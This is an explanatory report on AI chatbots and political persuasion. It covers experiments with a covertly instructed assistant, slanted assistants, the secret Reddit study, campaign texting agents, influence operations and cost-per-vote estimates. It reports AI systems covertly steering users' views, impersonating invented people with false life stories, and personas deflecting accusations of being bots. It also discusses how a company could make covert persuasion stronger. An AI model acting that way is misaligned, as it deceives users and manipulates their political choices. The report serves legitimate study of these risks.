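Weak models are an unlikely explanation. Velez and colleagues also tested the same two models in open conversations on Prolific. The table compares all their results, including the first result from the social media experiment described earlier.

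| Setting | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks on basic income, everyone assigned | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| Covert remarks on basic income, adjusted for exposure | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| Covert case for social media, participants paid to discuss it | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| Open conversation on basic income, same participants | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
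| Open conversation on basic income, Prolific, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| Open conversation on basic income, Prolific, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.02 |

In the social media experiment, the assistant also hid its purpose, yet the effect was about five times as large as in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but it suggests that covert persuasion can work when people spend a conversation on the subject. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the effect had fallen to 0.03 and could have been zero.

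The last three rows give another reason for caution about survey experiments. An open conversation moved people on Prolific much further than it moved the voters recruited by email. Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap, but people who take surveys regularly may also be easier to persuade. One referee suspected this of the participants in the study by Lin and colleagues.

### What users noticed

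On a five-point scale, people with the covert assistant agreed slightly more than the control group that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were slightly less willing to recommend it (by 0.13) or to keep using it (by 0.14). These differences were only just statistically significant. Among people who had the open conversation, ratings of whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them were 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control group's, compared with 0.13 for the covert assistant.

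Velez and colleagues conclude that a company steering its users would hurt its own business. The evidence is only suggestive. Trust in the assistant didn't fall, and people in the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else. But the researchers paid participants to keep talking, so the experiment couldn't show whether dissatisfied users would have left. Participants had also agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

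A company that wanted a larger effect could make its chatbot argue harder, but users might like the replies less. The researchers took 437 messages where the covert assistant had mentioned basic income in its reply, and generated a new reply to each under the open instruction. For 67% of the messages, a separate AI model predicted that people would prefer the covert assistant's reply.

### Would a determined company do better?

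Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The issue was chosen because it offered openings for persuasion and people lacked firm opinions on it, participants had to hold ten conversations a week to be paid, and the platform nudged them towards economics. A company trying to help a well-known candidate would probably achieve less, because contact of any kind has little effect on voters in American general elections.

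Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers used only a written instruction, but a company could also train its model to persuade, which made some models considerably more effective in the British experiments. It could give the chatbot slanted sources, or tell it to use more of the opportunities to persuade that the covert assistant passed up. The company could also make the chatbot lean left or right on every subject instead of arguing about one, although outside auditors would then have more to find. Its users might also have relied on the chatbot for years rather than weeks.

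The experiment doesn't test a campaign's own AI agent, which would contact voters openly and raise the subject itself. The low exposure in this study therefore isn't evidence of how such an agent would perform. The agent would have to get people to reply and keep replying. The open conversation shows what could happen once they do, but its participants were completing a survey that paid $10, whereas voters could ignore a text from a stranger.

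### How often people ask about elections

A chatbot doesn't have to introduce politics if the user brings it up. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The share of conversations about elections was similar for the assistant built by Velez and colleagues, where 0.74% concerned the midterms.

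The share of conversations about elections rises steeply as people come to vote. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was about ten times what it had been in September. In 2024, Anthropic put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before the presidential election.

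Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter article based on data that Anthropic released, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. It compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. Primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. By the article's count, politics made up only half a percent of conversations, far below Anthropic's 5.75%, because the article counted only conversations whose main topic was politics, while Anthropic counted any that touched on it.

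Even if few chatbot conversations are about an election, a large share of voters could be having them. If every user had 200 conversations in the months before an election and asked about the candidates in one of them, those conversations would make up only 0.5% of the total. The published figures don't include the number of people who ask about elections, and they cover only Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

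### Asking a chatbot how to vote

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson said he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement.

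Their discussion of the Senate race shows how a chatbot can favour a candidate without anyone intending it. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions taken by the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It said it had found less detailed material from her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and had avoided guessing. The answer was careful, but it told the voter much more about one candidate than the other. Whether that helps Capito depends on what the voter thinks of her positions.

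Chatbots sometimes help people decide whom to vote for. A Los Angeles voter interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, then linked to voter guides when she asked for well-regarded progressive groups. On the eve of the midterms, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

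The risk of steering is probably greatest in obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. People have also heard few other arguments about these votes. Lin and colleagues found their largest effects on one of them, the Massachusetts measure on psychedelics. The main obstacle in the basic income experiment was a shortage of openings, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a judge on the morning of the election would provide one.

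Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, raises a different concern in the NPR report. A chatbot may select information that supports the way a person already leans, leaving them more confident without having learned much. If so, voters who consult chatbots might become harder for a campaign to move. The usage figures can't show whether this happens, because they cover only what people asked, not what they did afterwards.

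### When the assistant has a slant

Experiments with politically slanted assistants come closer to this situation because participants ask the questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. Participants used it to learn about two little-known subjects, one usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to end than a standard marriage), and one usually popular with liberals, such as an old conservation law.

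Most people used the assistant like a search engine. In about 81% of cases they began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the assistant's opinion. Their views still moved towards its slant. Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to the conservative subjects than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable. On the liberal subjects, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already made people more favourable to them.

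The participants then played the role of a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, discussed it with the assistant and revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version of the assistant moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal version moved about the same amount the other way.

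These shifts are large compared with those from the covert remarks about basic income, though the slant was hidden in both studies. The difference is that Fisher and colleagues made everyone discuss the topic for at least three exchanges. Their results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a voter looks something up than to a chatbot's effect on all its users. The study was also small, its topics were obscure, and its model is several generations old.

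A chatbot can have a political slant even when nobody asked for one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the positions that models express without special instructions and found that these positions can also influence users' attitudes. The direction of the slant is hard to predict from a model's general reputation, because a model that is liberal overall may take conservative positions on a particular subject, such as climate change.

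It is less clear whether spotting a slant protects people. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, participants who recognised the bias moved as much as those who didn't. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned who would recognise it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They told a randomly chosen group of people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see ChatGPT as biased, and made ChatGPT less persuasive. A company whose steering became public might therefore lose influence as well as customers.

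### The secret experiment on Reddit

One earlier test took place outside a survey, among people who didn't know they were in a study. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that change their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

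The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The university also said the results would remain unpublished, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

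Without a published paper, other researchers can't properly check the claim about human comments. The comparison is hard to make fairly because ordinary users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The AI accounts also used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. Some posters may have been persuaded by a false life story, which a human liar could also have told.

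A delta is weak evidence of persuasion. Posters award it in public, on a forum that encourages them to, and it may mean only that a comment made them think. It doesn't show how far an opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The people who post there have also asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do.

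## Who already uses AI conversations to reach voters?

American campaigns were trying AI conversations before researchers had published most of the experiments described so far. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley had made thousands of calls, and that its developers said Daniels's campaign was the first in the world to use interactive AI calls. Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that in a test Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

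By the 2026 midterm elections, most reported cases involved text messages. Persuasion by phone seems to have developed more slowly. In April 2026, a Republican operative still described AI agents that phone voters as a future development, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*.

### How a texting agent works

Convos, which launched in 2025 as PubSent, is the best-documented supplier. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a campaign gives Convos the candidate's biography, policies and event details, which the AI agent uses to answer voters. Convos advises clients to keep the first text short by writing a sentence, introducing themselves and asking a question.

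Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, says its agent answers within 30 seconds and in any language.

Carroll also says the agent differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data, but the two are more alike than that suggests. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes these agents as the same kind of language model, loaded with material the campaign has approved. That material gives the model something accurate to draw on, but a voter can still ask about something it doesn't cover, as happened with Ashley.

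One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat who challenged the Republican congressman Riley Moore in West Virginia. Parsi told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He adopted the texting agent anyway, as another way to make people feel listened to. CBS News reports that such agents record what voters care about and, in some campaigns, try to change their minds.

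Nobody has a reliable count of the campaigns that use AI conversations to reach voters. Convos says it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had reached about half that target. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, says clients avoid publicity because they want to keep their methods secret and don't know how the public will react.

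This secrecy may give a misleading impression of who uses the technology. Daniels and Parsi are Democrats, yet strategists told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster. In a survey of political consultants reported by Axios, 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats used AI daily, but those figures cover all kinds of work, not just conversations with voters. Some Republican campaigns use AI to question simulated voters instead of real ones, which is quicker and cheaper than polling. However, Moore and colleagues found that the choice of simulated listener can change which persuader appears to work best.

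### How many voters reply

The published figures come from the firms and their clients:

| Sender | Texts sent or people texted | Reported response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, 2026 up to July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 people | About 0.9% |
| IONCandidate, one campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | Not given as a number | 2% |

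Santalucia says that a higher share of people, 5 to 10%, respond to Vector Political. But 5% of 2.5 million texts is 125,000, at least four times the number of conversations he reports. Both figures could be right if the firm texted the same people repeatedly. Five texts to each of 500,000 people would make 2.5 million texts, and a 5% response would then produce 25,000 conversations. Many responses may also have been a single word, such as a request to stop, which the firm didn't count as conversations.

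Santalucia also says that 10 to 20% of people who engage exchange ten or more texts, and that a few talk to the agent for hours. If that share applies to all the conversations, Vector Political had 2,000 to 6,000 with ten or more texts, or one for every 400 to 1,250 texts it sent.

Even these conversations are short compared with those in the experiments. If the voter and the agent take turns, ten texts make five rounds, while participants in the 2025 British experiments averaged seven. Texts are also usually brief, and an agent that keeps its answers short loses much of what seems to make AI persuasive, as the contest with the debaters showed.

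The AI company aKillion and the texting company Subtext announced their product IONCandidate in June 2026. They advertise a peak response rate of 4.77%, nearly five times what they call the industry standard. Their main example is a campaign whose 71,000 texts brought in 115 donations, with nearly 14% of the people who engaged becoming donors. At a 2% response rate, about 1,420 people would have engaged and about 200 of them would have donated, which is more than the 115 donations reported. The figures are consistent if the companies counted only about 820 people as engaged. A list of likely donors may respond more readily than a list of undecided voters, so the rates in the table are weak evidence of which firm has the better agent.

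### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it considered undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes one message, which offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and said, "I'm a virtual assistant". Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks and that the AI agent drew on Taylor's votes as a state legislator.

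The group's co-founder, Joe Bachman, said he turned to Convos after seeing that most residents hadn't chosen a candidate less than two months before the vote. Like the ballot measure on psychedelics, this contest is obscure, which makes it a promising place to try AI persuasion. Targeting undecided voters is harder to justify, because some of them, like Ruth, never change their vote.

Taylor won by 905,157 votes to 600,044 with 99% of precincts reporting, according to Heartland Signal's *Chris Taylor wins Wisconsin Supreme Court election, defeating conservative Maria Lazar*. Her victory is no evidence that the chatbot worked, because her lead was about 30 times the number of people who had replied to it, which the group puts at just over 10,000. The chatbot was also a small part of the effort to reach voters. America Votes, which coordinates a coalition of 18 organisations in the state, says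 that its members knocked on more than 90,000 doors and made over 220,000 calls before the election, and that its partners sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail.

Defend Our Courts could have collected better evidence cheaply. It had a list of 1.1 million people, so it could have left out a random tenth when texting and later interviewed people from both groups, as the Obama campaign did with its trial calls. But about 99% of the people texted didn't reply, so the conversations would have to be very effective for such a comparison to detect their effect.

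### What campaigns record about each voter

Texting firms sell campaigns information about what voters say, as well as a way to talk to them. *The Impact*, a newsletter from the Democratic consulting firm MFStrategies, advertised that PubSent tags every reply for "sentiment, topics, and support level" and shows which people need a call or message from a human. Convos also gives campaigns a summary of voters' most common questions and frustrations.

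According to Subtext's announcement, IONCandidate adds each exchange to the voter's file, groups voters by what they said instead of by age or neighbourhood, and passes sensitive or complicated conversations to staff. If the announcement is accurate, the product covers several of the steps an AI agent would need to find persuadable voters, since it asks questions, records the answers and directs limited staff time.

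What neither advertisement describes is any estimate of how much further contact would change a person's vote. Suppose the challenger's texting agent contacts three of the invented voters and tags their replies:

| Voter | Likely tags | Would more persuasion change the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Undecided, neutral | No |
| Priya | Leans to the incumbent, friendly, asks about schools | No |
| Tom | Firmly for the incumbent, hostile, mentions local services | Yes, if he hears about the hospital |

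A campaign using these tags would probably send volunteers to Ruth and Priya. The support tag comes from the voter's own words, but like the older support scores, it doesn't measure how persuadable the voter is.

The firms could use the same tags to build an uplift model if campaigns randomly chose who gets a follow-up. After enough campaigns, a firm might learn that hostile voters who mention local services respond unusually well. Subtext says that targeting improves as the platform has more conversations, but that doesn't follow without a comparison group, because a system that learns only from replies can predict who will reply but not whom a follow-up would persuade.

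Campaigns can also use the support tags to identify their supporters when trying to raise turnout. The topic tag may help with persuasion, since Liu and Velez found that adverts about an issue the voter had named did better than a strong general advert. But the tags cover only the voters who answer. For the other 99%, campaigns still depend on the records that Hersh considers nearly useless for finding persuadable people.

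### Objections from inside the texting business

Some people who run political texting companies criticise the use of AI to talk to voters. Josh Justice, who heads Peerly, a platform volunteers use to text voters, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical. He thinks a disclaimer would make it much better but would defeat the original purpose of such texting, which was for people to talk to one another. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which organises and raises funds for progressives, worries that chatbots will give false answers. He adds that users can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things", which would be especially damaging in the candidate's voice.

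Both men have a commercial reason to object, because their companies compete with the AI firms. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, objects because she doubts the approach is effective. She says political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is a poor way to rescue "channels that people already hate". A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who sends them, and that a personalised AI conversation wouldn't solve that. Phone makers such as Apple now filter many of these messages out of the main inbox.

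The AI firms answer that being open about using AI will win people over. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, says some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting an AI, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Convos encourages but doesn't require its clients to disclose the AI in the first text. A few states do require it.

### How people judge AI outreach

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether disclosure puts people off. The researchers surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the participant would talk with a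 human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them.

The table shows how much each detail changed people's average answers on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks differences small enough to be due to chance.

| Answer | AI instead of a human: US | UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
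| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Will avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

People found AI outreach less acceptable, by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, but were no less willing to take part in it. The results rule out a drop in willingness of more than about 0.2 points on the scale. People also seem to object to persuasion and AI for different reasons. Persuasion made them feel pressured, whereas they objected to AI more because they thought campaigns shouldn't work that way.

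Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the penalty for an AI that tries to persuade to be larger than the separate penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade added together. They found no sign of this. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures, perhaps because people who already disliked the outreach had less room to dislike it more.

People who avoid political conversations may even prefer to have them with an AI. In Britain, the more a person usually avoided such conversations, the more willing they were to take part with the AI relative to the human. The American result pointed the same way but could have been chance. If the pattern is real, texting agents could reach some people who would never argue with a canvasser. People who thought AI was risky objected to its use more strongly than others did.

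Participants in the experiments reacted to a description, and none of them received a text. Their average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, whereas only about 1% of people answer real campaigns. Participants also imagined an opponent challenging them on an issue they cared about deeply. A text offering information about an unfamiliar judge might annoy them less.

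Even so, the results suggest that using an AI agent could hurt a campaign in a way that response rates don't measure. The campaign can benefit only from the few people who talk to its agent, but anyone who reads the first text, or a news story about it, may think less of the organisation. The results also give campaigns a reason to present persuasion as information. The Wisconsin text did this by offering to answer questions, although the group behind it wanted Taylor to win.

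### Writing for other companies' chatbots

Campaigns can also influence AI conversations they don't run. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are adding question-and-answer pages to their websites and expanding short policy statements into detailed ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT search the web when people ask about a race, and their answers then include some of the campaigns' wording.

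This would have helped Rachel Fetty Anderson, the West Virginia Senate candidate, because ChatGPT found less detailed material about her than about her opponent. It also avoids low response rates, because the voter starts the conversation. But the campaign learns nothing about who asked, so it can't follow up or use the conversations to choose whom to contact.

### Covert operations and other countries

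In their 2026 study of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that AI already exchanges written messages with people on behalf of political campaigns and of groups that hide who they are. For campaigns, they cite the NPR report and a Convos case study of the Wisconsin race, both about the United States. They also note that campaigns in India and Brazil make heavy use of messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A texting agent would fit easily there, but this doesn't show that campaigns in those countries use one.

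On covert operations, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the influence operations in it used Claude to produce material for an audience, not to talk with individuals. One person in Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 false headlines for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of a political party. Another network ran about 70 fake news outlets and more than 250 social media accounts, focused on the Democratic Republic of Congo.

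The case closest to voter targeting was in Malaysia. Anthropic linked an Istanbul technology company to a platform that the company sold as a tool for political operations. The operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, using census data, election results and millions of voter records. The system focused on divisions over race, religion and royalty. The operators also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

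Anthropic documented the profiling and the fake accounts from the operators' use of its model. It found no evidence that the material had spread to genuine communities, and it couldn't verify the millions of views recorded by the operators' own software. Anthropic also doesn't describe the system questioning individual voters and deciding whom to pursue. The targeting worked by constituency, much as older campaigns target neighbourhoods.

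Two other cases come closer to covert dialogue. The same report lists an operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, that used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. Recruitment suggests contact with individuals, though not to win votes. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* summarises an earlier Anthropic investigation, which found more than 100 invented political personas that interacted with other users over long periods. When people accused them of being bots, the personas often answered with humour or sarcasm. This is evidence that AI has exchanged messages with the public under false identities, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

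These reports probably miss some operations. An AI company can see how people use its own models, but it sees much less of what happens on social media afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and rarely use just one platform. A group that ran an open model on its own computers would leave no trace with either company.

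## Could AI conversations change the result of an election?

Whether a campaign could change an election's result with AI conversations depends on how many people will talk with its chatbot, how much each conversation persuades them and how close the race is. It also depends on cost, which Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 by combining their survey experiments with small tests of ways to attract people to a chatbot.

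### The price of a vote

Their method is a single division:

cost per vote = cost per person reached ÷ rise in the chance that the person votes for the campaign's side

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people attracted by Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
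| Chatbot, Meta adverts offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people from the survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The journal version gives almost the same figures, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026). The similarity suggests that the assumptions behind the figures didn't change.

The "votes" in the table are opinions. They are based on the 5-point rise in support for more generous policies towards undocumented immigrants that remained five weeks after the experiment. Effects on voting for a candidate are usually smaller. If a conversation gains 1.3 points, about what each chatbot gained in the Harris and Trump experiment, a vote gained through Meta adverts costs $283, assuming the effect doesn't fade.

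The $53 figure also counts people who sent the chatbot only one message. In 59% of the paid conversations, the person said nothing. Counting only people who sent at least two messages raises the cost to about $73.

### The assumption that decides the ranking

Adverts and chatbots had similar effects in the survey experiments. Adverts look more expensive in the table because Chen and colleagues assumed that adverts keep only 1% of their effect in real life and that chatbots keep all of theirs.

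The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Chen and colleagues asked them how much of a video's effect would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advert, but didn't ask about chatbots. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

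Applying the same discount to both methods reverses the ranking:

| Share of the survey effect kept | Advert | Chatbot, Meta adverts | Chatbot, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $48 |
| 50% | $2 | $147 | $96 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $4,780 |

Chen and colleagues compared the advert in the bottom row with the chatbots in the top row. Within any one row, the chatbot that relies on Meta adverts costs about 74 times as much as the advert, so it is better value only if conversations keep at least 74 times as much of their effect as adverts do.

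Discounting the effect of chatbots as much as that of adverts is probably too harsh, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention, while an unskippable advert can play with nobody watching. But assuming that conversations keep their full effect is too generous. Chen and colleagues found that people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, an open conversation moved voters recruited by email only 44% to 64% as far as the same two models moved people on Prolific. If conversations keep half their effect, a vote costs $147.

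The experts' 14% looks too high for adverts. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political adverts in 2024 (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). At $7 a vote, that money would have bought about 270 million votes, far more than Americans cast. Some of those adverts were meant to raise money, and an advert surely persuades less on the tenth viewing than on the first, but neither comes close to explaining the gap.

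Even at 1%, the answer depends on the price of an advert. Chen and colleagues used the practitioners' figure of $50 per 1,000 views. Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 would put the cost of a vote between $5 and $16.

Better models have since made chatbots more competitive with adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that conversations raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video advert featuring a human advocate. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the advert's figure came from an earlier experiment and was adjusted to fit the new sample. To match adverts on cost per vote, conversations would now need to keep a share of their effect about 49 times as large as adverts do on immigration, or 32 times on the minimum wage, instead of 74.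 Nobody has measured either share in a real campaign, so it is unclear which method wins votes more cheaply.

### Every voter for under $1 million?

An article in MIT Technology Review estimated a much lower cost, less than $1 million for AI to message every voter in the United States. That is less than half a cent for each of the country's roughly 260 million adults.

The estimate may well be right about the cost of generating the text, but it leaves out the cost of getting people to read it. In the first Meta test, a conversation cost $3.68, and nearly 99% of that went on attracting people. At that price, $1 million buys about 272,000 conversations, or one for every 960 adults. If each conversation had an effect of 5 points, together they would gain about 13,600 votes. If the effect were half a point, they would gain about 1,360.

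Too few people are willing to talk with a chatbot for a larger budget to solve the problem. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes, or 13 for each of the 435 congressional districts. On Meta, fewer than 1% of those who saw the paid advert sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, about 130 per district. They add that this may be an upper bound, because a university ran the adverts and people tend to respond better to universities than to other senders.

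### One state, 21,000 conversations

Suppose a campaign shows the paid advert to 2.4 million people, half the adults in a hypothetical state. At the response rate in the test, the advert leads to about 21,000 conversations and costs roughly $77,000. If each conversation raises the person's chance of voting for the campaign's candidate by 5 percentage points, and all of these people vote, the candidate gains about 1,050 votes. If the effect is a tenth as large, the gain is about 105 votes.

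A tenth is a reasonable pessimistic case. It is close to the experts' median estimate for adverts. The covert arguments in the field experiment also had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, though this was partly because many people never heard them.

Winning 1,050 votes from the opponent shifts the lead by 2,100. The table shows how many voters would have had to switch to overturn some real results, and how many conversations that would have taken.

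| Contest | Winner's lead | Switches needed | Conversations at 5 points | Conversations at 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 13th district, US House, 2024 | 187 | 94 | 1,880 | 18,800 |
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 269 | 5,380 | 53,800 |
| Arizona, president, 2020 | 10,457 | 5,229 | about 105,000 | about 1.05 million |
| Wisconsin, president, 2016 | 22,748 | 11,375 | about 228,000 | about 2.3 million |
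| Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2026 | about 305,000 | about 153,000 | about 3.1 million | about 31 million |

At the full effect of 5 points, 21,000 conversations would have been enough to change the result in Florida but far too few in Arizona. At a tenth of that effect, they would not have been enough in Florida either. That many conversations would probably have been enough in the California district at either effect size, but an average district has only about 600,000 adults. Showing the advert to half of them would produce about 2,600 conversations, which would be enough at 5 points but far too few at 0.5.

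A campaign also doesn't know beforehand that a race will be decided by 187 votes. Suppose 3 million people vote in the invented state, and the best forecast is a tie, with a standard deviation in the lead of 3 percentage points, or 90,000 votes. The chance that the candidate would otherwise lose by fewer than 2,100 votes is then a little under 1%. If the effect were a tenth as large, the chance of changing the result would be about one in 1,100. A campaign might still consider $77,000 a low price for a 1% chance of changing the result of a Senate race.

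### When choosing people or places would help

The hypothetical campaign has little reason to be selective about voters. It could easily afford more conversations but can't find more people willing to have them, so it should talk with everyone who answers.

A poorer campaign with $5,000 can buy about 1,360 conversations, which would gain it 68 votes if each conversation moves a person by 5 points. If it could advertise only to people whom a conversation moves by 15 points, as in the earlier example of perfect selection, it would gain 204 votes. With the imperfect screen from that example, it would gain about 91.

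When turnout is low, a campaign can save a lot of money by talking only with likely voters. *Tailored Truths* (2025) argues that cheap AI persuasion would put local council and district attorney races within reach of many groups, and gives turnout in council elections as around 15%. At that turnout, a campaign that talks with people regardless of whether they vote wastes about 85% of its conversations, and a vote that would cost $74 if everyone voted costs about $490. Choosing people who voted in the last few local elections, which voter files record, would avoid most of that waste without any guess about who is persuadable.

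Choosing the right place to advertise matters even more. The 57,000 votes from a national campaign on Meta would make little difference if spread evenly, but 130 extra votes could decide an unusually close House race. A campaign can't move votes from elsewhere into that district, so it can only advertise there and hope that enough local people respond.

### When both sides have a chatbot

The calculations so far assume that only one side uses AI. If the opponent also holds 21,000 conversations with an equally persuasive chatbot, both campaigns have spent $77,000 for an expected gain of zero. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* notes that some attempts at persuasion backfire by making people more committed to their existing opinions.

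The two campaigns' effects cancel out only to the extent that the campaigns are evenly matched. If the opponent has 15,000 conversations, the first campaign still comes out 300 votes ahead. No one has tested what happens when the same voter talks with both chatbots. The second conversation might undo the effect of the first, or the voter might side with whichever chatbot they talked to last.

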